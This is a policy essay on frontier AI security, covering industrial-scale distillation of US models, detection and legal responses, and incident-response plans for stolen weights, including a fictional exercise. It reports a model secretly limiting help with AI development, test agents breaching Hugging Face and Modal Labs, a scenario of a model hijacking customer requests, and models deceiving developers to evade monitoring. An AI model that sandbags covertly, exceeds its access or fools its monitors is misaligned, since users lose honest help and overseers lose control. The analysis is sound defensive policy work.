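In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said that others had tried to distil their models. Lawfare notes that Google's example involved 100,000 queries to Gemini. Anthropic reported more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed them to the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax.

Anthropic traced the accounts through network addresses, shared payment methods and details attached to the requests. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic caught MiniMax before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

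On 23 April, Kratsios issued a memorandum accusing foreign entities, mainly in China, of industrial-scale distillation. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had run the largest campaign yet (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). American officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne reports that the Chinese side defended it as a standard technique and said it was open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

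The American government made its accusation in much more detail on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026). The agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The companies allegedly bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and switched automatically to another route when a provider blocked them.

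Some details in the advisory need correcting. The agencies write that DeepSeek distilled a list of American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the first versions of R1 and V3. Either the dates are wrong or the agencies mean later versions. Their list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI lets anyone download. These errors do not refute the main accusation, but a government would need a more careful record to impose penalties.

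China's Commerce Ministry rejected the advisory the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, reports the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers use around the world, including in the United States. The ministry accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies.

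Anthropic's September report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), lists distillation as one of seven kinds of abuse. The table combines Anthropic's February figures with the June count from OODA Loop's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* and the September counts from EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). Zhipu is another name for Z.AI.

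| Company | Reported | Period | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not given | Over 150,000 | Unknown |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not given | Over 3.4 million | Unknown |
| MiniMax | February | Not given | Over 13 million | Unknown |
| Alibaba | June | 22 April to 5 June | Over 28.8 million | 640,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
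| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. Moonshot's September total is almost twice DeepSeek's, but it covers a longer period, and DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times as high. All the figures come from Anthropic, and only Anthropic can see the logs. Some of the increase since February may reflect better detection.

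### How much distillation explains the narrowing gap

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers described distillation as only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. The Brookings Institution, cited by Just Security, says distillation may partly explain how Chinese laboratories come close to the frontier with far less computing power.

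The number of exchanges is not enough to determine how much a rival gains from copying. If each of the 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba produced 2,000 tokens, the total was about 300 billion tokens, or 0.6 per cent of a 50-trillion-token training text. But developers use such data late in training, when a small amount of good material can change a model a great deal, as DeepSeek's 800,000 examples did.

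The middle view seems most likely. Companies would be unlikely to keep running campaigns of this size if they gained nothing from them, but they cannot learn how to train and run a large model efficiently from a model's answers.

Better evidence may come soon. EconoTimes reports that, by Anthropic's own early results in October, its safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If other American developers achieve the same and distillation is the main cause, the gap should widen during 2027. Kratsios similarly argues in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as detection improves.

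### Contracts, regional bans and account limits

OpenAI's terms bar customers from using its output to develop competing models, with some exceptions, and Anthropic's terms require permission to do so. These terms give a developer clear grounds to close an account. They are much less useful against a foreign company that signed up under false names, because the developer would have to prove who was behind the accounts and then find a court that could make the company pay.

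Distillers get around regional bans, such as Anthropic's ban on Chinese-owned companies, by buying access from proxy services, which the three agencies say are known as "transfer stations". Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. A regional ban makes access more expensive and less reliable, but it also pushes ordinary Chinese users into the same networks, where their requests help hide the distillers.

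Limits on each account do little to stop copying. For example, a rival that wanted 10 million exchanges in 30 days would need about 333,000 a day, which it could spread across many accounts that cost, say, $20 each for the month.

| Daily limit per account | Accounts needed | Cost of accounts |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 334 | $6,680 |
| 100 | 3,334 | $66,680 |
| 10 | 33,334 | $666,680 |

If the limit is ten times tighter, the rival needs ten times as many accounts, which a proxy service can supply. Even the attack in the last row costs far less than training a frontier model, and a limit that tight would drive away most honest customers. With 20,000 accounts, the rival would need only 17 exchanges per account per day, fewer than many office workers make.

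The real campaigns look much like this, and a limit of 1,000 exchanges a day per account would not have stopped them. The radio station WDEZ reported that the campaign linked to Alibaba peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 860 per account. The June figures, spread over almost 25,000 accounts and 45 days, average about 26 exchanges a day per account.

### Linking accounts

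A limit becomes much more effective when the developer applies it to each group of accounts that appear to be working together. Suppose software traces the 3,334 accounts in the second row to 20 groups that share payment cards, network addresses or timing. If each group may make 1,000 exchanges a day, the rival gets 20,000 a day and needs 500 days to collect 10 million, by which time the model it is copying will be out of date.

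The content of requests can also help developers detect copying. Anthropic gives the example of a prompt that asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show its complete reasoning. Such a prompt is unremarkable on its own, but tens of thousands of variations from hundreds of accounts, all aimed at the same narrow skill, are hard to explain as ordinary use.

Linking accounts can also make legitimate users look suspicious. Students at a university may submit the same homework question from the same network address, and a company may legitimately buy 2,000 accounts with one card. Developers should require several independent signs before treating accounts as one customer, and give large customers a way to explain themselves.

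### Hiding reasoning and altering answers

Reasoning traces, the steps a model writes out before its answer, are especially valuable to a distiller because the student model can learn those steps as well as the result. OpenAI has shown customers only summaries of these traces since it released o1 in September 2024. Distillers have tried to get around such limits. DeepSeek prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, while Moonshot tried to reconstruct Claude's traces.

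Anthropic has since tightened its handling of reasoning. EconoTimes reports that distillers then extracted 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens, and that the filters could block harmless requests in fewer than 0.1 per cent of cases. The tighter handling causes some problems for honest customers. Anthropic warns that programs that rewrite earlier parts of a conversation may need changes. A customer who cannot see a model's working also finds it harder to work out why it made a mistake.

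The three agencies also recommend that developers "subtly alter" their responses to suspected distillers to make the data less useful. This is their most troubling suggestion, because suspicions are often wrong. If a detector flagged a hospital by mistake, the hospital would get slightly worse answers without knowing it.

A related measure has already caused an outcry. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, describes how Anthropic's Fable model secretly limited its help with developing frontier language models. Anthropic apologised in June and made the safeguard visible. Developers should refuse openly or close the account. If a government lets developers secretly alter answers at all, it should require strong evidence against the particular customer and a person's approval.

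### Sharing signals

A distiller that gets access through several companies may look like an ordinary customer to each of them. The agencies want model developers, cloud platforms and API resellers to compare what they see. Anthropic says that industry partners who had observed the same actors helped it attribute some of the February campaigns. Monthly meetings would be of little use for this, because MiniMax needed less than a day to switch to a new model.

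According to ASIS International, Michael Kratsios of the White House wrote that the government would tell American companies about foreign distillation attempts and help them coordinate. Lawfare doubted that the plan would frighten Chinese laboratories, but companies may still benefit from warnings based on intelligence they can't collect themselves.

### What the law allows now

Distillation itself is legal. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the three agencies call the technique legitimate. The legal dispute is about how a company obtained the answers and what it had promised to do with them.

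Copyright is poorly suited to this, because American law protects only work with a human author, and OpenAI's terms give the customer whatever rights exist in the output. Trade-secret law may be more useful. The federal statute allows reverse engineering but counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret, and opening a fake account is arguably misrepresentation. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that using a bot to copy a large database of insurance quotes could be misappropriation, even though the public could look up individual quotes. A developer would still have to persuade a court that answers it sells to millions of people contain a secret. It would have a stronger case for reasoning traces that it hides from users.

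### What a government could require or forbid

A ban on distillation would be a mistake because it would prohibit normal engineering as well as the copying campaigns. A government could instead prohibit using false identities or proxy accounts to evade a developer's restrictions. An American court could then reach an American reseller that knowingly supplied the accounts, even though it might never reach the Chinese company.

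The case for a duty to detect distillation is weaker than the case for a duty to guard weights, because a developer already loses money when a rival copies its model. Cloud platforms and resellers have less reason to look for copying, since they earn money from the traffic and the developer bears the loss. A detection duty would therefore do more good if it covered them too. A regulator could test compliance by hiring people to run a mock campaign from 1,000 accounts, each sending 100 requests a day. If the company noticed on the fifth day, the testers would have collected up to 500,000 answers, a figure the regulator could compare with other companies' results.

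Requiring developers to report distillation campaigns would fix some of the problems with today's figures. Every developer could report the number of accounts, exchanges and tokens involved in each calendar month, the models and skills the distiller targeted, and the evidence for naming a particular company. Officials could then see whether a campaign had shrunk or moved to another developer's models.

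Existing law may allow the government to penalize distillers. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, signed in January 2023, provides for sanctions on foreign companies that knowingly take part in significant thefts of American trade secrets, if the thefts threaten the country's security or economy. It is unclear whether a model's answers contain such secrets, and so whether the act covers distillation. The Commerce Department can also put a company on its Entity List, which restricts exports to it, including chips, but doesn't prevent it from opening API accounts under other names. The department listed Zhipu in January 2025, but the agencies say the company had distilled billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 by the middle of 2026.

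Chip controls may help indirectly. Anthropic argues that large-scale distillation needs advanced chips, so restricting access to them also limits distillation. But distillation also weakens the controls, because it reduces the computing power a rival needs. Sanctions could also provoke the countermeasures that China has threatened.

Developers that share signs of copying with each other may worry about antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission stated that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. It is less clear how that statement applies to information about a rival that pays for API access. A narrow exemption could let developers exchange network addresses, payment details and patterns of requests, while still prohibiting them from discussing prices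 or agreeing on whom to serve. Each company would decide for itself whether to close an account.

### Objections from competition, research and open science

If every leading developer bars customers from using its output to build competing models, newcomers lose access to the best tools for building their own. These terms protect the leading companies whether or not the newcomer is Chinese or its model is dangerous. A government that enforced them in full would be using security policy to limit competition. The government has better reason to act when a company copying a model targets an ability that could do great harm, or lies about its identity.

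The charge of a double standard has some merit. Fortune (2026) notes alongside Anthropic's accusation that the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case over books it had used. Developers who trained on other people's writing without asking are in a weak position to call the use of their own output theft. This doesn't excuse creating thousands of false accounts, but it is another reason for the rule to target deception.

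Researchers publish collections of model answers so that others can repeat and extend their work, and ordinary web pages now contain a lot of text written by models. A company can therefore train a model on Claude's answers without opening an account, so a model that calls itself Claude is not necessarily the product of a secret campaign to copy Claude.

A reporting duty that began at one million exchanges a month from linked accounts would exempt most research, including the work of university groups. Shanghai Jiao Tong's project used about 5,000 answers, while Anthropic attributed 30,000 times as many exchanges to Alibaba. But the threshold might also miss DeepSeek's first reported campaign, which used just over 150,000 exchanges and focused on reasoning and grading. A regulator could therefore add a lower threshold for accounts that use false identities, which honest researchers have little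 reason to do.

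## What to do when weights or secrets have leaked

A developer can stop someone from distilling its model by closing their accounts, but it has no such control over someone who has already copied its weights. The developer's actions in the first hours still affect how much harm follows, and many of them work only if prepared in advance. A government can therefore require the developer to write and practise a response plan in addition to its security plan.

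### What existing guides cover

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) is an early proposal for such plans. It applies the stages of ordinary cybersecurity response (preparation, monitoring, execution and follow-up) to a model that proves dangerous after release. The developer can respond by restricting certain users, limiting the number of requests, removing capabilities, prohibiting some uses or shutting the model down.

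The framework is most useful on who may decide to shut down a model. In one scenario, a model starts hijacking other customers' requests at one in the morning, while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The night shift leader consults the plan and shuts the model down without further permission. O'Brien and colleagues compare this shared authority to Toyota's Andon cord, which any worker can pull to stop the production line. They also want developers and safety-critical customers to agree on fallbacks, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff.

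O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions all depend on the developer controlling access to the model. The restrictions therefore have no effect on a stolen copy.

The EU Code requires signatories to have a security team that handles breaches and recovers from them "in a timely and effective manner", but it does not list the steps. It is more specific about records, requiring developers to document the chain of events behind a serious incident, its root cause and the response, and to keep those records for at least five years. The Code warns that the relevant information may be scattered or overwritten by the time a developer notices an incident, so record-keeping has to start beforehand.

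Under the Code, an incident is resolved once the developer has taken measures to repair the harm, "if possible", and to assess and reduce the remaining risk. A developer can therefore treat a theft as resolved while the thief still has the model. If it had to wait until the thief no longer had the model, the incident might stay open forever, but a regulator should ask the developer to keep looking for copies after the incident is resolved.

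Official emergency guides are broader. China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published an advisory guide in 2025 on emergency response for generative AI services. It grades incidents by severity and covers preparation, monitoring, response and review. In the United States, CISA published a playbook for sharing information about AI security incidents in January 2025, and NIST revised its general guide to incident response, SP 800-61, in April 2025. Developers can build on these guides, but they need extra steps for a leaked model, which they can no longer switch off.

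### A plan with named decisions

The table sets out a plan that a government could require. The time limits are suggestions, and each person named needs a deputy.

| Step | Decision | Who decides | What to arrange beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Whether to declare an incident | Security lead on duty, without asking a manager | Alerts that reach a person at any hour; a public address for reports from outsiders |
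| Establish what left and who has it | Whether to assume a complete copy | Chief security officer, within four hours | Register of copies; records of outgoing data |
| Cut access | Which accounts, links and servers to close | Security lead for the first 24 hours, then the chief executive | Tested switches; contracts that let the developer act at suppliers' sites |
| Preserve evidence | What nobody may delete or restart | Chief lawyer | Logs on a separate system; investigators already under contract |
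| Replace credentials | Which to replace first | Head of infrastructure | A list of what each key opens |
| Warn those at risk | Whom to tell first, and how much | Chief security officer | Contacts for safety-critical customers and likely victims |
| Call in the authorities | Which agencies to involve | Chief lawyer | Named contacts and a secure way to reach them |
| Reassess the danger | What the model can do without safeguards | Head of safety testing | Test results for a version that does not refuse |
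| Review | What to change, and by when | A board committee, advised by outsiders | A budget for repairs |

Several of these steps have to happen at the same time. The team should save a server's logs and memory before rebuilding it, but it should not let weights keep leaking while it collects evidence. It can stop the leak and preserve the evidence by disconnecting the server from the network but leaving it switched on. As with an abusive API customer, quietly watching the intruder is worth the risk only if they cannot reach anything important.

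The second step needs a default, because the team may argue for days about incomplete logs. If the team cannot rule out within four hours that a complete copy left, the chief security officer should act as though it did. A mistaken warning to a few software makers does much less harm than a week of silence after a real theft.

The developer also has to reassess how dangerous the model is, because the thief can remove the safeguards that made it acceptable to sell. In 2023, Pranav Gade and colleagues spent less than $200 retraining a version of Meta's Llama 2 to stop refusing harmful requests. The EU Code already requires signatories to give their evaluation teams access to the model version with the fewest safety mitigations. A developer should keep the results of those evaluations with its response plan, so that it knows on the first day whom a stolen model could hurt.

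### How the response depends on what leaked

| What leaked | First priority | What the developer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Complete weights | Warn likely victims and protect the models not yet stolen | Perhaps the copy, if the thief has not passed it on |
| Partial weights | Stop the rest from leaving, including from backups | Most of the model's secrecy |
| Login credentials | Cancel them and trace everything they opened | Control of the accounts, but not data already read |
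| Training methods | Identify who received them | Little, except through a court order against a known recipient |
| Details of safeguards | Restrict the dangerous capability while rebuilding the filter | Protection, once the new filter works |

A developer can still contain a leak of partial weights. If a thief has taken 600 gigabytes of a 2-terabyte model, the 1.4 terabytes the thief still lacks matter more than the part already stolen. The thief may try to get the rest from a backup or another data centre, so closing one connection is not enough.

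A stolen credential may lead to others, as happened in an attack on Fireworks AI, a company that runs models for other businesses. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the coding company Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Those records contained more credentials, which led to a tampered software extension in Cursor's marketplace cache. Replacing the first key would not have been enough. The team has to identify everything each key could open and assume that an attacker read any passwords stored there.

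Developers should be more discreet when training methods leak, because publicly confirming which leaked document describes the real method would help every rival who has seen it. The developer should tell the authorities and pursue the recipient privately. If it can show that a competitor has the document, a court may forbid the competitor to use it, but the order cannot undo what the competitor's engineers have already learned.

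If a safeguard's details leak, the developer should search old requests as well as watch new ones, because someone may have used the information before anyone noticed the leak.

### What is still possible when complete weights are gone

The developer can ask websites to remove public copies. American copyright law has a fast procedure for this, but if the person who posted the file objects, the site generally restores it after 10 to 14 business days unless the developer sues. It is also unclear whether copyright covers weights at all, since a training program rather than a person set the numbers. Trade-secret law offers stronger remedies against a known thief, and in extraordinary cases a federal court can have officers seize the copies without warning. Neither law helps much with file-sharing networks, where thousands of people hold the file and no single website hosts it.

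Companies that rent out computers have more influence, because a large model needs expensive machines. O'Brien and colleagues propose that these companies have a direct line to the police and help identify who is running a stolen model and shut it down. The developer could supply a digital fingerprint of the file, but changing a single weight changes the fingerprint. Comparing a sample of the weights would work better, if the computing company can read them. Confidential computing, which developers use to hide weights from the companies whose machines they rent, would also hide a stolen model from those companies. A state or a rich criminal group can avoid these companies by using its own machines.

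Helping likely victims fix their software, starting with the software that hospitals and water companies use, would probably protect more people than searching the internet for copies of the model. The developer still has the model, so it can use the version without safeguards to look for the same weaknesses a thief would find, and report them to the people who can fix them. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Mozilla used a preview of Mythos to find and repair 271 weaknesses in its Firefox browser, which shows that this approach can work on a large scale.

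Repairs take time to reach every computer, though. Fortune (2026) argues that AI can now find and exploit flaws so quickly that defenders may be left exposed. The developer should therefore also tell operators how to protect systems they cannot repair yet, for example by disconnecting them from the internet.

The developer cannot control the stolen copy or find out how many others exist. A thief may offer to delete the file in return for money, but nobody can verify the deletion, so the developer would be relying on a criminal's promise. Paying might be worth considering only if the file is encrypted and the thief has not yet opened it.

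### How developers handled past leaks

Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a link to the files on the forum 4chan. Meta asked websites to remove copies but kept giving researchers access. Within days of the leak, a programmer had the smallest version running on a laptop. Removal requests were too slow to prevent such use. In July, Meta released the weights of a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

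In January 2024, an anonymous user posted a model called "miqu" on Hugging Face, and other users noticed that its answers closely resembled those of Mistral's models. Three days later, Mistral's chief executive confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked an old model. Mistral had put a watermark in that copy, a hidden mark that can help identify a leaked file. The company suggested that the poster credit it and did not demand removal. That was a sensible response for an old model with modest abilities, but it would be a poor one for a model that can break into hospital computer systems.

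Neither leak is known to have caused large-scale harm, but the leaked models were much weaker than today's. The leaks are therefore better evidence of how fast weights spread than of how dangerous a leak would be now.

Leaked credentials have also given outsiders access to unreleased models. The security journalist Brian Krebs reported in May 2025 that an xAI employee had published a key on the code-sharing site GitHub that gave access to dozens of private models, including unreleased versions of Grok. GitGuardian, a firm that searches for exposed keys, warned the employee on 2 March, but the key still worked on 30 April. The firm then contacted xAI's security team, which told GitGuardian to use the company's bug-reporting programme. The file disappeared from GitHub within hours. A single contact address that the security team reads every day might have ended the exposure almost two months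 sooner.

Anthropic had a similar problem with Mythos Preview, which it had limited to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking ability. *Claude Mythos Accessed By Discord Group For 2 Weeks Before Anthropic Noticed* reports that a small group gained access on 7 April 2026, the day the company announced the model. Bloomberg reported the access on 21 April, after a source gave it screenshots and a live demonstration. The group could still use the model then, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.

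One member worked for a contractor of Anthropic. The group guessed the model's online address partly from information about Anthropic's practices that hackers had earlier stolen from Mercor, a supplier of AI training services. After a supplier leaks such information, a developer should change any address that an outsider could predict from it. SC Media's *Anthropic probes alleged third-party breach of Claude Mythos* reports that Anthropic began an investigation and said the access had not spread beyond the supplier's systems. Because the group never had the weights, Anthropic could still end the group's access completely.

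Anthropic caused a different leak through its own mistake on 31 March 2026, when a new version of Claude Code, its coding tool, included a file that pointed to the tool's full source code. According to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), an outsider quickly found the file, and copies of the code spread across GitHub within hours. Anthropic attributed the leak to human error in packaging the release and said it exposed no customer data or credentials.

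Anthropic withdrew the release and sent GitHub a copyright notice, which initially removed about 8,100 repositories. It later narrowed the notice to one repository and 96 copies, as APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports. TechDefused quotes the company's explanation that the repository named in the notice was linked to its own public one, so the notice affected more repositories than intended. The leaked code remained available anyway, and IBTimes UK's *'More Open Than OpenAI'* called the attempts to remove it futile. A developer should draft such notices in advance and have someone check which pages they cover.

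The leak also raises doubts about Anthropic's earlier review. Fortune (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code exposed its source code in a similar way in February 2025. A review that ends in a promise to be more careful can easily fail. An automatic check that blocks any release containing source code would have been a better response to the first leak, and an auditor could have tested it.

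### Why the first account is often incomplete

Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026 that someone was misusing its internal credentials. It first notified customers the next day, according to the Taiwanese news report *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026). In its first public bulletin, on 9 October, the company said it had found no sign of access to customers' models, according to *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026). On 24 October, attackers used a breach at an outside cloud company to reach Fireworks' development machines. Fireworks detected them the same day.

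On 9 November, 34 days after the first discovery, Fireworks confirmed that attackers had accessed "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" belonging to a limited set of customers. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) links this loss to the first break-in, while 林 and 杨 connect the wider losses to the second. A customer would need Fireworks to clarify when its model was taken.

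Fireworks hired outside investigators, called the police, replaced credentials and isolated the affected systems. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that one customer, the office software maker Notion, learned of the incident on 2 November, disconnected from Fireworks and deleted all its data there. Four days later, Fireworks warned that attackers might have accessed that data. Deletion prevents further loss, but a customer should save a copy first, or it may never learn what the attackers could have read.

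The July break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's test agents was also wider than first reported. Fortune (2026) confirmed that the agents had breached a second company, Modal Labs, through a weakness in a customer's code. Neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had named Modal in its account of the incident.

Hugging Face's and OpenAI's responses cover much of a good plan. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) lists closing the original hole, rebuilding the affected machines, replacing credentials and calling the police. The company also changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week. OpenAI had its Safety and Security Committee oversee its review. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check what the agents had done, and two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to assess the agents' behaviour (OpenAI, 2026).

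A plan should therefore require a first warning within hours, even if the developer can say little more than "we do not yet know whether weights left", and corrections as the facts emerge. Waiting for a complete account would have kept Fireworks' customers uninformed for a month. The first notice should also avoid reassurance that the evidence cannot support, such as "We have found no sign of access to models" when nobody has checked the storage logs.

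### A theft discovered nine days late

The fictional company Larkfield AI can test its response to a leak with an exercise based on two gaps it acknowledges in its security plan: 400 of its Lark-2 servers lack confidential computing, and the landlord still vets the technicians at the second site.

In the exercise, a technician uses a maintenance password at 02:10 on Monday 1 February 2027 to copy a compressed, 1-terabyte version of Lark-2 from one of those servers to a portable drive. The copy takes about 17 minutes at one gigabyte per second. The server sends an alert about an unknown drive, but alerts from that site go to the landlord, who files this one as routine maintenance.

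| Time | What the team learns | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday 10 February, 09:00 | An engineer comes across the alert | 09:15: the security lead on duty declares an incident |
| 09:45 | The drive was connected for 19 minutes, long enough for a full copy | The chief security officer assumes complete loss and cancels the technicians' passes and maintenance passwords |
| 10:30 | The landlord's cameras keep only 14 days of video, so the recording will disappear on 15 February | The chief lawyer has the landlord save it. Engineers disconnect the server but leave it on |
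| 11:30 | The technician resigned on 3 February | The chief lawyer calls the police and the national cyber agency. The contact list is out of date, which costs 40 minutes |
| 13:00 | Old test results show that Lark-2, without its refusals, can write working attacks on a hospital billing program | The chief security officer warns the program's maker and the hospitals' security network |
| 16:00 | The other 399 servers have the same weakness | The chief executive keeps them running but bars everyone except Larkfield's own staff from the server halls |
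| Thursday, 10:00 | Two cloud companies agree to look for customers running Lark-2 | The head of infrastructure sends them samples of the weights through a secure channel |
| Friday, 15:00 | A journalist has heard about the theft | The chief executive confirms it and says what customers should do, but does not describe the method |

Legal reporting deadlines also run during the exercise, so the chief lawyer needs a separate list of them.

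The nine-day delay matters because the thief can start running the model immediately. One server producing 5,000 tokens per second could generate about 3.9 billion tokens in nine days. If an attempt to break into a network takes 2 million tokens, that is enough for more than 1,900 attempts. If the alert had reached Larkfield at 02:10, a guard might have stopped the technician at the door before the only stolen copy left the building. By 10 February, Larkfield has to assume that more copies exist.

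The team started warning hospitals within four hours of finding the alert, largely because it had already tested Lark-2 without safeguards. If it had first needed to spend two weeks on those tests, the hospitals would have received no warning or one too vague to act on.

The exercise should produce a list of fixes with deadlines. In this example, Larkfield would send alerts from the second site to its own security team, have the landlord keep video for 90 days, and check the contact list every month. A regulator could ask how long each decision took and check whether that time falls the next year. The second exercise should start at 3 a.m. on a Sunday with the chief executive unreachable, to test whether the plan works outside office hours.

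### Whether to withdraw the service

Larkfield also has to decide whether to keep selling Lark-2. If it stopped, the thief would still have the copy, but honest customers would lose the service, and some of them may be using it to defend themselves against the thief.

Withdrawing the model helps if the service itself has become more dangerous. An intruder may still be inside the servers that run it, or may have altered the weights. The theft may also help other people get past the filters, because someone with a copy of the weights can test millions of phrasings in private and publish those that make the model comply. Attacks can also carry over between models. In 2023 Andy Zou and colleagues developed strings of text on small open models that also got past the safeguards of several commercial ones. In another scenario from O'Brien and colleagues, a leak at one company helps attackers defeat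 a different company's filters, and the second company then withdraws its own model.

The decision therefore depends on what share of misuse passes through the API. If thieves use their own copy for 2,000 harmful tasks a month and customers complete 50 through the API, withdrawal would prevent only 2 per cent of the total. If the thieves publish a way around the filters and customers then complete 1,500, withdrawal would prevent 43 per cent. Developers will not know these numbers precisely, but their monitoring can show whether successful attacks on their filters are rising.

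A partial restriction will usually be better than a full shutdown or no restriction. Larkfield could switch off Lark-2's hacking ability for everyone except vetted defenders and keep translation and office work available. In response to the Fireworks breaches, Fireworks similarly suspended self-service uploads and downloads of datasets, and Notion disabled one feature that had relied on Fireworks. The developer could also move customers to an older model, but should first check that the same tricks do not work on it.

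These choices are easier if contracts already allow them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend exceptions to promises about uninterrupted service, so that a developer does not restore a dangerous model to avoid penalties. They also suggest that developers could pool the cost of withdrawals, as shipowners do for large losses at sea. Pooling would also reduce the harm to a careful company that loses customers to rivals when it shuts down a model. The pool would need rules against paying for losses caused by neglected security.

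After a theft, the law should require the developer to decide within 24 hours whether the API has become more dangerous, record its reasons and give them to the regulator. If those reasons are poor, the regulator should be able to order restrictions after asking hospitals and other critical customers what they would lose. The law should not require developers to withdraw the API automatically after every theft, because that would give them a strong reason not to look closely at suspicious logs and would let a thief shut down a competitor's product.

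Publishing stolen weights so that defenders have the same tool as the thief makes sense only if copies are already easy to find. When a single group has the model, publication would let thousands of others misuse it, and the developer could help defenders just as well by giving them vetted access.

Larkfield has a stronger case for pausing the training of Lark-3 than for withdrawing Lark-2. Customers do not depend on Lark-3 yet. If the investigators can't say how the thief got in, or whether anyone else used the same route, each new checkpoint could be stolen too. The head of infrastructure can save the latest checkpoint, take it offline and resume training when the security flaw is fixed. A two-week pause would be expensive, but it would protect weights that are still secret, which withdrawing Lark-2 would not do.

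## When a leak must be reported to the government

During an incident, a developer's chief lawyer has to decide whether the law requires a report before turning to the list of reporting deadlines. If a model has been stolen but has not yet hurt anyone, the developer probably has to report the theft in the EU but not in any of the three American states with frontier AI laws.

A second exercise for the fictional Larkfield AI shows the difference. Someone copies the complete weights of Lark-2 on Monday 1 March 2027, and Larkfield discovers the theft on Wednesday 10 March. As far as anyone knows, the thief has not used the model. All three state laws are in force by then, and Larkfield sells in the EU and has signed the Code of Practice.

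### What counts as a reportable incident

The EU Code requires a report on a "serious cybersecurity breach", including the exfiltration of model weights. Samwald and colleagues define exfiltration as "access or transfer of weights or associated assets" from secure storage by the model itself or an unauthorised actor. This definition includes an intruder opening the storage without copying anything. The Code does not define "associated assets".

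The better reading of the Code is that a theft is a serious incident even if it has hurt nobody, because the Code sets a separate deadline for reporting exfiltration, which would have little purpose if the developer could wait for harm to occur. There is a good argument against this reading. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of fundamental rights, and the Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing reading. The Commission could settle the question with a sentence of guidance. Until it does, a developer that has signed the Code should report the theft.

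The American definition is much narrower. A "critical safety incident" is one of four things:

- unauthorised access to, modification of or exfiltration of a frontier model's weights "that results in death or bodily injury";
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

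The Illinois General Assembly enacted the injury condition in these words. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An act to amend the general business law, in relation to transparency* (2026), the amended RAISE Act, contain the same condition.

The theft of Lark-2 from Larkfield does not meet the first definition, because nobody has been injured. It would not meet the second even if Lark-2 were worth more than the $1 billion threshold for property damage, because Larkfield still has its own copy and the harm must come from something the model does.

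The fourth definition doesn't require any injury, so the legislators were willing to act on risk alone in some cases. A developer must report a model that tricks its monitoring software, even though it need not report the theft of an entire model.

All three laws also have a 24-hour reporting rule for emergencies, but it has the same weakness. It applies when a "critical safety incident" poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. A theft counts as one only after it has injured someone, so the developer has to give the emergency warning only if the theft then puts more people in danger.

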